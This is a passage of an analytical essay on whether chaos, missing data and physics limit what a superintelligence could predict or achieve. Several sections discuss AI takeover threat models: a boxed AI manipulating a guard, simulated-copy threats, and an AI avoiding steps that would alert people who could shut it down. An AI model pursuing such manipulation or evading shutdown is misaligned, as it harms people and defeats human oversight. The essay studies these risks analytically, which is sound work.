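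But the search relied on data about the weather it was predicting, and nobody has found a way to identify such starting conditions in advance. At four days, the corrections reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%, so they partly made up for GraphCast's own faults. The longer runs required such fine adjustments that the calculation needed twice as many bits per number, and weather instruments are nowhere near that precise. The two-week limit may well be too low for large-scale patterns, but next year's storms would still be unpredictable with a month-long horizon.

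### Three bodies in space

Chaos also affects much simpler systems, such as three stars or black holes that orbit one another. *Physical limit of prediction for chaotic motion of three-body problem* (2013) gives a case to test the horizon formula on. It takes the starting uncertainty to be about 10^-60 of the size of the system. This comes from the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^-35 m, below which the idea of an exact position may have no physical meaning. In simulations, the error grew to the size of the system after about 810 units of time. For a similar system, *On the inherent self-excited macroscopic randomness of chaotic three-body system* (2014) reports a growth rate of 0.1681. With that rate, the formula gives

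$$T = \frac{\ln 10^{60}}{0.1681} \approx 822$$

which is within 2% of the simulated figure.

*Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length* (Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen, 2020) simulated three bodies that start at rest and fall towards each other. A simulation is precise enough if running it backwards returns the bodies to where they began. For three massive black holes, up to 5% of cases would need a precision finer than the Planck length, so no agent could predict them. A follow-up, *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II* (2023), calculated that an error the size of the Planck length must grow by a factor of 10^32 to 10^51 to match the size of the system. Smaller systems need less growth, so they become unpredictable more easily.

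Even a chaotic system can have predictable parts. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) found regions of regular motion among the chaotic ones at every scale examined. If the system starts inside a regular region, a tiny disturbance does not change the outcome.

Chaos can also be too slow to matter. AI Impacts notes that the flow of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but that errors in predicting it probably take at least 100,000 years to grow substantially. The flow is therefore predictable for any human purpose, although earthquakes remain hard to forecast because rock breaks much faster than the mantle moves.

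### Chaos in neurons and brains

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects evidence on chaos in nerves and brains, largely from a 2003 review. Single neurons can fire steadily, in a regular rhythm or chaotically. The classic experiments used the squid's giant nerve fibre, though sometimes stimulated in ways that would never occur in a living animal. In a small network of guinea pig neurons, uncertainty about the network's state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

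The same system can also be chaotic under some conditions and regular under others. In salamander larvae and people, the retina responds in the same way to each flash of a slowly flashing light. Above 9 flashes per second only every second response is the same, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 the responses become chaotic. In rabbits, the neurons that process smells normally fire chaotically, but switch to a regular pattern when the rabbit smells something it has learned to recognise. A brain may therefore be more predictable when dealing with something familiar.

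*Chaotic Dynamics and Effects of Cognitive State in Human Single Neurons* (2025) analysed recordings of more than 1,800 neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, and found signs of chaos in a substantial share of them. During a memory task, the firing became more complex, but similar states moved apart more slowly than at other times. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) suggests that chaos may help a brain estimate probabilities, based on two neuroscientists' computer model rather than measurements.

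The evidence is less clear for the whole brain. Electrodes on the scalp record the combined activity of millions of neurons, and researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or just noise. Recordings of epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, with uncertainty doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, but brain activity during a seizure differs from activity during normal thinking.

AI Impacts infers that even the best possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. This inference seems to confuse how quickly errors grow with how long a forecast lasts. If the copy began with an error of one part in a million, the error would have to double 20 times to become as large as the signal. This would take 6 to 10 seconds at the rate measured in seizures, and 0.1 to 0.2 seconds at the rate measured in guinea pigs. The copy would soon stop matching the original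 in either case, but nobody has measured how soon for a healthy human brain.

It is also unclear how much of this chaos affects behaviour. For atomic noise to change a decision, every level from proteins to whole networks would have to pass the disturbance upwards. If one level averaged it out, the levels above would be unaffected, just as small changes in voltage don't flip a computer's bits. AI Impacts thinks disturbances probably do pass through every level in some parts of the brain in some circumstances, but knows of no evidence that proteins in the human brain amplify quantum effects as some proteins in plants and birds do. A person's choice may also stay the same when the details of neural activity change. For example, somebody who always drinks tea will probably choose tea tomorrow, whichever neurons fire first.

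### The argument from chaos

Heninger and Johnson reason that skill at a task often depends on predicting the results of each possible action. Where chaos makes those predictions impossible, more intelligence helps little, and no agent can do very well. Researchers can prove this limit for particular systems, so it is more specific than a general doubt about how far intelligence can go. Since parts of the brain seem to be chaotic, Heninger and Johnson think the limit probably applies to some human behaviour.

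Long plans are therefore bound to fail if they require particular people to react in exactly the right way, one after another, with no chance to correct mistakes. A boxed AI would need such a plan to cause everyone's death with a single remark.

Chaos could also limit manipulation. A superintelligence might copy a person's brain into a computer, try thousands of messages on the copy and send the person the one that worked best. That would fail if the copy soon stopped behaving like the original. An image or text designed to trigger one precise reaction would also be unreliable. A threat to torture simulated copies of someone would be unreliable too if the AI could not make copies good enough for the person to wonder whether they were a copy.

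Heninger and Johnson also doubt that a detailed simulation would be the best way to predict people. Beyond the forecast horizon, average weather for the time of year is a better guide than a detailed weather model. Similarly, rules of thumb might predict a person best, including the ordinary method of imagining oneself in the other person's place. AI Impacts suggested that the limit on how much people can be manipulated may be fairly low. It proposed checking this against the most effective brainwashing people have managed, but had not yet done so.

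According to the investigation, if no level of the brain averages out small disturbances, then emulating a particular brain may also be impossible, and anyone who relied on brain emulation to show that AGI is feasible should become less confident. But an emulation could fail to predict one person's next thought and still think like a person, just as a weather model still produces realistic weather after it stops matching the actual weather. AI could also be built without copying a brain.

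AI Impacts grants that many tasks leave ample room for improvement, and that people are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable. It expects intelligence to give some advantage even where there is chaos. It calls its list of affected arguments "a springboard for discussion, not a list of conclusions". The investigation therefore supports low limits on how accurate certain predictions can be, but AI Impacts does not claim that superintelligence would be safe.

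### Would it also rule out human success?

Critics object to a stronger version of the argument, which holds that a superintelligence could not plan well enough to defeat humanity because planning requires prediction and the world is full of chaos. The same reasoning would imply that people cannot plan well enough to run airlines, eradicate smallpox or land on the Moon. People have done all three, so a world with a lot of chaos must still contain enough order for an intelligent agent to achieve a great deal.

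Defenders of the stronger version would have to show that people have already found nearly all the order an agent could use. That seems unlikely, since people keep finding more, as they did when they used AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins.

The objection shows that we cannot infer safety from chaos, but it does not refute Heninger and Johnson's narrower claim. Some predictions can be impossible for every agent even though people succeed at many other things.

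### Steering without predicting far ahead

An agent that can keep intervening does not need a long forecast. In the pinball example, suppose a player can measure the ball's distance from its planned path to within 0.1 mm before every bounce and nudge it back. Each nudge leaves the ball at most 0.1 mm off course, and the next bounce multiplies this error by about five. Because the player then corrects it again, the error never exceeds about 0.5 mm, however many times the ball bounces. Without the nudges, a forecast based on the same measurement fails after three or four bounces.

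Sometimes the controller does not even have to measure anything. A pendulum balanced upside down is unstable. If it consists of a weight on a light 20 cm rod, a small tilt grows about a thousandfold every second, so even a tilt of a ten-billionth of a radian makes it fall within about four seconds. But the pendulum stays upright if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough. When the rod tilts, the upward and downward jerks do not quite cancel out, and on average they push it back towards the vertical. The condition for stability, when the shaking is small and fast, is

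$$a^2 \omega^2 > 2 g l$$

where $a$ is how far the pivot moves either side of its middle position, $\omega$ is $2\pi$ times the number of vibrations per second, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and $l$ is the length of the rod. If the pivot moves 1 cm each way, about 32 vibrations per second are enough. The motor needs no information about which way the pendulum is about to fall.

Engineers use feedback to control chaotic systems as well as systems that are unstable but not chaotic, such as an ordinary upside-down pendulum. The hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor is turbulent, and fast controllers keep it in place by adjusting magnetic fields many times a second. Sensitivity even helps the controller, because small pushes can have large effects.

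AI Impacts recognises that an unpredictable system may be controllable, but says the controller must act on the same kinds of disturbance that the chaos amplifies, before the errors grow too large. To control every detail of a brain, it would have to intervene at some places inside the brain more than once a second and with microscopic precision, which cannot be done through conversation.

Manipulators need far less control. A fraudster who wants a bank transfer does not care which neurons fire. If the victim becomes suspicious, the fraudster can tell from the reply and tries another story. An AI talking to someone could do the same. Given this feedback, the unpredictability of people's exact reactions does not show that they are hard to manipulate. The argument from unpredictability keeps some force when the manipulator has a single chance or loses contact. A person who leaves the conversation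 and talks to friends may not end up doing what the AI wanted, and the boxed AI with one remark to make cannot adjust after making it.

### Averages and safer plans

Chaos often leaves averages predictable. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in London on a given day next year, but January will almost certainly be colder than July. The same applies to people. Suppose an attacker sends a fraudulent message to 1,000 employees and each has a 1% chance of falling for it, independently of the others. The attacker cannot tell who will respond, but the chance that at least one does is

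$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 99.996\%$$

Heninger and Johnson accept that averages are often predictable, and that a superintelligence could be better than people at finding such patterns. They add that in some chaotic systems the averages themselves change unpredictably, or depend on exactly how the system started. AI Impacts suspects that parts of the brain behave this way. Where they do, past behaviour is a poor guide to future behaviour. The predictability of many averages counts against the claim that a population is safe from manipulation, but it is little evidence of whether an AI could win over one particular guard.

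A good planner can also avoid depending on chaotic steps. Heninger explains that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They rarely let it bounce among the disks. These professionals have a strategy that works consistently, although Heninger concludes from the 12 bounces that a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan one. His calculation limits how far ahead anyone can predict a freely bouncing ball, but it does not establish a ceiling on the score. This is the strongest objection to the claim that chaos puts a low ceiling on skill, because it shows that a task can contain an unpredictable process and still leave plenty of room for skill to improve the score.

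Checking progress makes long plans more reliable too. If a plan has 20 steps and each works 90% of the time, the whole plan succeeds only about 12% of the time. If the planner can notice a failure and retry that step once, with the same chance of success, each step works 99% of the time and the whole plan about 82%. A planner can also wait for the right conditions. In June 1944 the Allies postponed the invasion of Normandy by a day because of bad weather, and went ahead when forecasters predicted a short break. They needed a forecast for the next day or so, and forces that were ready to go when the weather was good enough.

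Waiting and retrying do not help if the goal itself is a chaotic detail, such as rain on a particular field a year from now. Retrying is also impossible if the first mistake ends the plan, for example by alerting people who can shut the AI down. An AI facing this risk would have reason to prefer plans with fewer unpredictable steps, or to wait until it could survive a mistake.

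## What cannot be learned without data and experiments

An agent needs feedback to correct its plans along the way. It also needs information to learn anything new about the world, and thinking harder cannot replace that information. Information theory, the mathematics of messages and uncertainty, sets exact limits on what an agent can learn or control with a given amount of evidence. The time that experiments take is a more practical limit, and it may change.

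### A lock with a million codes

Suppose a lock opens with a six-digit code that a machine chose at random. Trying the million possible codes one by one takes about 500,000 attempts on average, or 58 days at ten seconds each. A superintelligence would need as many attempts as a child, because all the codes are equally likely and reasoning can't narrow them down.

Evidence shortens the search. If someone who knows the code reveals whether it is even, that rules out half the codes. Each further yes-or-no question can halve the remaining codes, and twenty answers are enough because $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

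Most questions are worth less than a bit. Suppose the answer is "yes" for a fraction $p$ of the remaining codes. With probability $p$ the answer is "yes" and eliminates the other $1-p$, and with probability $1-p$ it is "no" and eliminates $p$. On average the answer eliminates

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

of the codes. This is never more than half, and it reaches half only when $p$ is 1/2. Trying a code on the lock is a question with $p$ equal to one in a million, so it eliminates about two codes on average. Eliezer Yudkowsky states the general limit in *That Alien Message* (2008): nobody can expect one more bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

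A clever burglar can still open many real locks in less than 58 days. Owners often choose birthdays, so he can try those first. If each dial of a cheap lock clicks at the right digit, he can set the six dials separately, in at most 60 turns. Both methods use information that a less observant person would miss, and a silent lock with a random code provides no such information.

### How much an ideal learner has to see

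Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction that nobody can compute, is also how AIXI learns about its surroundings. Ray Solomonoff, who described the method in the 1960s, proved a bound on its total error in 1978. For a sequence of zeros and ones, Hutter (2000), in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, gives a form equivalent to this one, leaving out a constant that does not depend on the true rule:

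$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[(M_t - \mu_t)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2} \, K(\mu)$$

- $t$ is the position in the sequence of the bit to predict.
- $\mu$ (mu) is the true rule that produces the sequence, and $\mu_t$ is the probability it gives to a 1 at position $t$, given all the earlier bits.
- $M_t$ is the probability that the ideal learner gives to a 1 at the same position.
- $(M_t - \mu_t)^2$ is the squared error of one prediction.
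- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the sequences that the true rule might produce.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true rule.
- $\ln 2$ is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.
- $\sum$ means "add up over all predictions", however many there are.

If the shortest program has 100 bits, the total expected squared error is at most about 35. A probability that is off by 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25, so the learner can expect to be that far off at most about 139 times, even if it predicts forever. It would eventually pick up patterns that hardly any person would notice. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of a sequence made of every 74th binary digit of pi.

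The formula guarantees that the ideal learner does well, but it takes the lock example to show that other learners must do worse. Suppose a screen displays the code as 20 binary digits, one after another. Each digit is a coin toss to any learner, so the best it can do is give probability 1/2 each time. The total squared error is then 20 × 0.25 = 5, while the bound for a 20-bit program is 6.9. The ideal learner therefore has little room for improvement, and in a world with 20 unknown bits, every learner has to see about 20 bits.

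The bound also does not specify when the errors will occur. A long, simple sequence may suddenly become complicated, and the learner will then make new mistakes, even after years of correct predictions.

### What feedback adds to control

A similar limit applies to agents that act. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure disorder by entropy, the average number of bits someone would need to learn which state a system is in:

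$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

Here $X$ is the state of the system, and $p(x)$ is the probability that the state is $x$. The lock's code has an entropy of 19.9 bits, and a code that everybody knows has an entropy of zero. Their theorem is

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C)$$

- $\Delta H_{\text{closed}}$ is how far a controller that observes the system can reduce the entropy ("closed-loop" control).
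- $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the largest reduction possible for a controller that acts blindly ("open-loop" control).
- $C$ is the state of the controller, which determines what it does.
- $I(X;C)$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that the controller's state reveals about the system's. It equals $H(X) + H(C) - H(X,C)$, where $H(X,C)$ is the entropy of the two together.

Touchette and Lloyd give the example of a system with two states and a controller that can either flip the state or leave it alone. A lamp behind a closed door, with a button outside that switches it on or off, works the same way. Someone who wants the lamp off but has no idea whether it is on gains nothing by pressing the button, so $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is zero. If she looks first, she gains one bit of information, presses only when the lamp is on, and removes the whole bit of uncertainty. With a sensor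 that is right 90% of the time, she gains 0.53 bits and reduces the uncertainty by the same amount.

An agent can achieve some things with very little information, and these often include crude or destructive goals. A switch with a fixed "off" position turns a lamp off from either state, so the agent doesn't need to look first. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* gives the hand brake as an example of blind control, since it works the same way whatever the car is doing. A farmer who ploughs a field doesn't need to know where each weed is.

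The theorem also applies to the pinball player who nudges the ball before every bounce. Each bounce multiplies errors by five, which adds $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits, of uncertainty. To keep the ball on course, the player has to gather at least that much information per bounce.

*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states the bound for a single action, but an agent that acts a thousand times can gather new information each time. The theorem also doesn't measure how much a bit matters. In 1944 the German army badly needed to know whether the Allies would land in Normandy or near Calais, which was one bit of information if both were equally likely.

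### Could an AI improve its predictions by changing itself?

Sebastian Benthall drew a conclusion about risk from the need for data. In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), he starts from a formula by the philosopher Nick Bostrom for how fast an AI's intelligence would grow:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

The left side is the rate at which intelligence $I$ rises over time $t$. $O$ is optimization power, the effort that goes into improving the system, and $R$ is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. A smarter system can put more effort into improving itself. If $O$ rises in proportion to $I$ while $R$ stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If $R$ also rises in proportion to $I$, growth is only linear, and there is no explosion.

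Benthall therefore asks how recalcitrant prediction is, since hacking, persuasion and most other skills depend on it. He models a predicting agent with Bayes' theorem:

$$P(H|D) = \frac{P(D|H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

$P(H)$, the prior, is the probability of a hypothesis $H$ before the data $D$ arrive, and $P(H|D)$ is its probability afterwards. $P(D|H)$ is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and $P(D)$ is their probability across all hypotheses. An agent could improve its predictions in four ways, and Benthall looks for the limit of each. Most of the replies in this table come from comments on the LessWrong copy of *Don't Fear the Reaper*.

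| What could improve | Where Benthall thinks it ends | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | At an exact calculation | Exact calculation is out of reach for real problems, so much of intelligence consists of finding good approximations |
| Speed | At the hardware's maximum | A capable system could obtain more hardware |
| Prior | It cannot start, because a prior is what the agent believes before it has any data | What an agent learned yesterday is its prior today |
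| Data | No known end, but the data must come from outside | An AI with internet access has far more data than it can process |

He concludes that an AI cannot improve its predictions much by changing its own algorithms, and that rules on data storage and hardware may matter more than work on AI design. He says his case against an intelligence explosion is "not a decisive argument".

The main objection in the comments, which resembles Gwern's reply to Naam, is that improvement must end somewhere but could end far above the human level. To rule out an explosion, Benthall would need recalcitrance to rise at least in proportion to intelligence in the range just above the human level, and he gives little evidence that it does. Progress since then also counts against him. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of performance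 by a factor of three to six a year. These estimates show that the algorithms were nowhere near their limit, but not what a sealed-off AI could do alone, because human researchers found most of the improvements by running experiments.

Benthall is right that an AI has to get new facts from outside itself. One of his critics agrees that strictly limiting an AI's access to data would probably slow an intelligence explosion. But an AI that can read the internet, run experiments or ask people questions is not limited to self-modification, and developers already give their systems this kind of access.

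### Relativity from a falling apple

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* is about how far an agent could get with very little data. In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140, and one day the stars begin to change brightness, one each second, with each change carrying one bit. After about a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, and they have ten years to study them before the next batch arrives. They notice that some groups of 32 bits resemble their neighbours and work out that the message is a picture of a world with five spatial dimensions. By the third picture, they have worked out most of that world's physics. The senders are slow and not very intelligent, and humanity eventually tricks them into building nanomachines for it.

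Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can infer from given data, but thinks it is far beyond what people infer.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, disputes the claim that video of the fall could be enough. A frame of 640 by 480 pixels in 24-bit colour holds more than 7 million bits, while the basic equations of physics fit on a page or two. But a camera with its lens cap on also records millions of bits, and they reveal nothing about the room. Titotal grants that the first few frames would reveal a lot, perhaps including that there are objects,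 that space has three dimensions and that the apple accelerates. He objects that later frames mostly repeat earlier ones and that few of the bits have anything to do with gravity.

Under Newton's law of gravitation, every mass attracts every other, but in a video of two apples falling side by side, both go straight down with no visible pull between them. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10^-12 newtons, which would move each by about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds (titotal gives a tenth of that, apparently because of an arithmetic slip). A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, an AI watching the video would have to assume an object outside the picture some 10^25 times heavier than anything in it. Other explanations, such as a camera inside an accelerating spaceship, seem simpler.

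Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls weighing about 160 kg, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Telling Newton's theory from Einstein's is even harder. Early evidence for relativity included a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, which astronomers found by comparing many decades of observations. For an apple near the ground, the two theories differ by roughly one part in a billion, which is far too small for a webcam to detect. titotal also reveals that the apple and the grass in his illustrations were computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither theory of gravity.

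On the apple, titotal has the better argument. Yudkowsky wrote only that relativity would be a hypothesis under consideration, and a learner that lists every short set of equations would eventually list relativity. But it could do that without seeing an apple, and it could not use the theory until it knew which of its many hypotheses was true. Yudkowsky's own rule implies that a bit uncorrelated with the question is worthless.

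Yudkowsky's wider point, that people leave a great deal of information unused in data they already have, still holds. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of an unknown planet, and astronomers found Neptune within a degree of that position. As titotal himself says, a real AI would also start with far more than three frames, because it would have the published results of centuries of experiments.

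### Trial and error

It is harder to say how much an AI could learn from those records without new experiments. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern AI model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it written before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and electromagnetism. They also discuss, but do not settle, the hypothesis that current systems mainly recombine human concepts and cannot form new ones from raw observations. If the hypothesis is true, an AI might have to develop its concepts at the pace of experiments.

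*Limits to Learning*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the available data limit what any intelligence can achieve. On this view, people surpass chimpanzees mainly because they imitate each other and accumulate what works, and a lone genius adds little. Arctic explorers starved where the Inuit lived well because the explorers had never learned how to survive there. AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human experience at Go within days because it could produce unlimited data by playing against itself. An AI could not practice taking over the world in this way, so the essay concludes that it would have to fail conspicuously first. The essay still regards a slow rise of many cooperating AIs as dangerous.

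The argument is sound for tasks unlike anything tried before, but weaker for plans made of familiar steps. Fraudsters, hackers and generals have left long records of what worked and what failed, and an AI can study all of them. Many copies of one AI can also make separate attempts and share the results, which avoids the isolation that limits a lone genius. Some of the attempts an AI needs for practice would be visible, so people would have a chance to notice them if they were watching.

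### Amodei's list

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the need for experiments part of a general account of what intelligence can achieve. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he borrows the economist's idea of marginal returns, the gain from adding one more unit of something. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and more pilots hardly help if there are no planes left. He asks what intelligence needs alongside it, and lists five things that limit its returns:

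- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and chemical reactions take the time they take.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, so nobody can predict them far ahead.
- Constraints from humans. Laws, clinical trials and people's habits slow down changes that are technically possible.
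- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, for instance.

Amodei thinks these limits matter most at first and that AI will gradually find ways around some of them. For example, an AI could invent a cell-culture test that replaces an animal test, or help design a better particle accelerator. He attributes much of the progress in biology to a few discoveries that let scientists measure or change living things in new ways, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and expects AI to increase the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

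Suppose a two-year project consists of six months of thinking and 18 months of experiments. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still leave 18 months of experiments, making the project only a third faster. To make the project ten times faster, everything that AI cannot speed up has to fit into a tenth of the original time. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on AI reducing the number or length of the experiments.

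### Designing a medicine and testing it

Genewein and colleagues point out that digital researchers working at superhuman speed would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. They add that more capable systems might need fewer experiments, because they could start from better hypotheses. How much time that saves depends on how often the hypotheses are right and how long each test takes.

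Protein designs can be tested fairly quickly. Suppose an AI designs proteins to attach to a particular target, and each design independently has a 10% chance of working. About nine in ten would fail, and finding out which would require laboratory tests.

Yet 10% would be enough to be very useful. A batch of 20 designs would contain at least one success with probability

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

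Some targets are harder than others, so real batches would vary more than this. But the laboratory can test all 20 at once, and a failed design costs little.

A protein that binds its target is still far from being a medicine. Companies usually test a drug on people in three phases, first for safety in small groups and finally for effectiveness in large ones. In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (2019), Wong, Siah and Lo found median durations of 1.6, 2.9 and 3.8 years for the three phases. These add up to more than eight years, and only about one in seven drugs that enter the first phase wins approval.

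Even in an emergency, testing takes much longer than design. In January 2020, Moderna and its government partners settled the design of a COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorized the vaccine eleven months later, and an AI that designed it instantly would have brought that date forward by two days.

### Which delays an AI could shorten

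Choosing better experiments saves the most work when researchers have been testing possibilities one by one. In the lock example, it reduces 500,000 attempts to 20 questions, even though the lock responds no faster. In medicine, an AI could help by proposing drugs that work better. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, which makes their benefit hard to detect.

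Running experiments in parallel saves time when none of them depends on another's result. The 20 questions about the lock can all be asked at once, because each is about a different binary digit of the code. Large trials save time in the same way. Pfizer's vaccine trial could compare the vaccine with a placebo only after enough volunteers had caught COVID-19. With about 43,000 volunteers, it had 170 cases in less than four months. With half as many volunteers, it would have taken about twice as long. The British RECOVERY trial compared several treatments with a single control group, and within 100 days it had shown that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, saved lives.

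Simulation can replace an experiment when scientists already know the relevant rules and have enough computing power to apply them. It works perfectly for Go and well for many problems in engineering. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in such fields, an agent can get more data by using more computing power. They also warn that models trained repeatedly on their own output can stop improving or get worse, unless some form of search or checking improves that output first. A simulation computes the consequences of what its builders know, so simulating a lock a billion times cannot reveal a code they don't already know, and simulating the body cannot reveal a side effect that depends on biology nobody has yet measured.

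Some results still take time to appear. RECOVERY counted deaths within 28 days, so each patient's result took up to 28 days however many patients took part. Showing that a drug prevents dementia ten years later takes about ten years, unless doctors can rely on an early sign such as a protein in the blood. But early signs can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting fewer deaths. A large trial then found that patients on two of the drugs were more likely to die. An AI might find better early signs, but it would need long-term data to confirm them.

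Other delays exist to protect people. Regulators require safety checks, and ethics committees forbid highly informative experiments that would harm volunteers. An AI that ignored these rules could skip the delays, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and diseases to run their course.

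## Physical limits and where self-improvement would stop

Thinking takes time and energy, just as experiments do. Computers and brains are physical objects, so physics limits how much either can compute with a given amount of energy, matter and space. These limits are so far above what brains and present machines achieve that AI progress would probably stop for some other reason before reaching them, though it could still stop far above human ability.

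### Four limits on every computer

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum energy needed to erase information. Erasing a bit means resetting it to 0, whether it was 0 or 1 before. At the microscopic level, the laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so the lost information has to go somewhere. It usually ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The minimum heat is

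$$Q = k_B T \ln 2$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and $T$ is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, erasing a bit costs at least 3 × 10^-21 joules.

The other three limits concern speed, memory and communication. In their formulas, $m$ is the computer's mass, $E$ its energy, $R$ its radius and $d$ the distance a signal travels. The speed of light is $c$, Planck's constant is $h$, and $\hbar$ is $h/2\pi$.

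| Limit | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bremermann's limit on processing speed | $mc^2/h$ | 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for 1 kg |
| Bekenstein bound on stored information | $2\pi R E/(\hbar c \ln 2)$ | 2.6 × 10^42 bits for 1 kg within a radius of 10 cm |
| Speed of light, which sets the shortest delay | $d/c$ | a third of a nanosecond to cross 10 cm |

Landauer's limit applies only to computing steps that lose information. As Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, other steps don't have to produce heat. Swapping 0 and 1, for example, loses nothing, because a second swap restores the original. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done with reversible steps. A real machine would still make errors, and removing them takes energy. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reviews objections to Landauer's principle and describes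 a way of erasing memory that uses up angular momentum instead of energy. Landauer's formula therefore limits today's kind of computer, but perhaps not every possible computer.

Bremermann's limit also needs a correction. Lloyd reports that critics accused Hans-Joachim Bremermann of misinterpreting the uncertainty principle. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin later proved that a system with average energy $E$ needs at least $h/4E$ seconds to change into a clearly different state, so it can perform at most $4E/h$ operations per second. If all the energy in a kilogram of matter went into computing, the limit would be 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, four times Bremermann's figure.

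Nobody is likely to build Lloyd's one-litre "ultimate laptop", whose memory is a plasma at more than half a billion degrees. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would require it to give off about as much power as the Sun. A kilogram of ordinary matter, storing one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10^40 operations per second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the ultimate laptop's speed limit by a factor of at least a thousand, but lowers the limit for the ordinary-matter computer only from 10^40 to 10^39. The dispute therefore matters little for any machine that engineers might build.

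### What a brain does with 20 watts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. At room temperature, Landauer's limit would allow it to erase

$$\frac{20}{3 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21}$$

bits per second. To see how close brains come to this, we need to know how much computing they do, and nobody has a precise answer.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts. One approach was to count what neurons and their connections do. Another started with the computing AI needs to approximate part of the brain, such as some of the visual system, and scaled up to the whole brain. A third used Landauer's limit to argue that the brain's energy supply caps how much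 computing it can do.

Carlsmith found estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second plausible for matching the human brain. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. He stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

These estimates can be compared with what chips could do on the same 20 watts. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule. They assume each operation erases about ten bits, so Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule.

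| System using 20 watts | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Brain, low estimate | 10^13 |
| Chips in early 2025 | 2 × 10^14 |
| Brain, middle estimate | 10^15 |
| Brain, high estimate | 10^17 |
| Chips at Landauer's limit | 6 × 10^20 |

On the middle estimate of how much computation the brain does, it is about five times as efficient as the chips of early 2025, and the limit for ordinary chips is 600,000 times the brain's efficiency. On the high estimate, the limit is still 6,000 times the brain's efficiency. But if matching a brain took 10^21 operations per second, ordinary chips could never do it on the brain's 20 watts.

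A machine also doesn't have to run on 20 watts. A data centre using a gigawatt could perform 10^22 operations per second with chips of that efficiency, matching ten million brains on the middle estimate, or 100,000 on the high one. At Landauer's limit it could match 30 trillion brains, or 300 billion. Its signals could also travel much faster than a brain's, up to the speed of light. Even at 100 metres per second, a nerve signal needs 1.5 milliseconds to cross a 15 cm brain, and light travels 450 km in that time.

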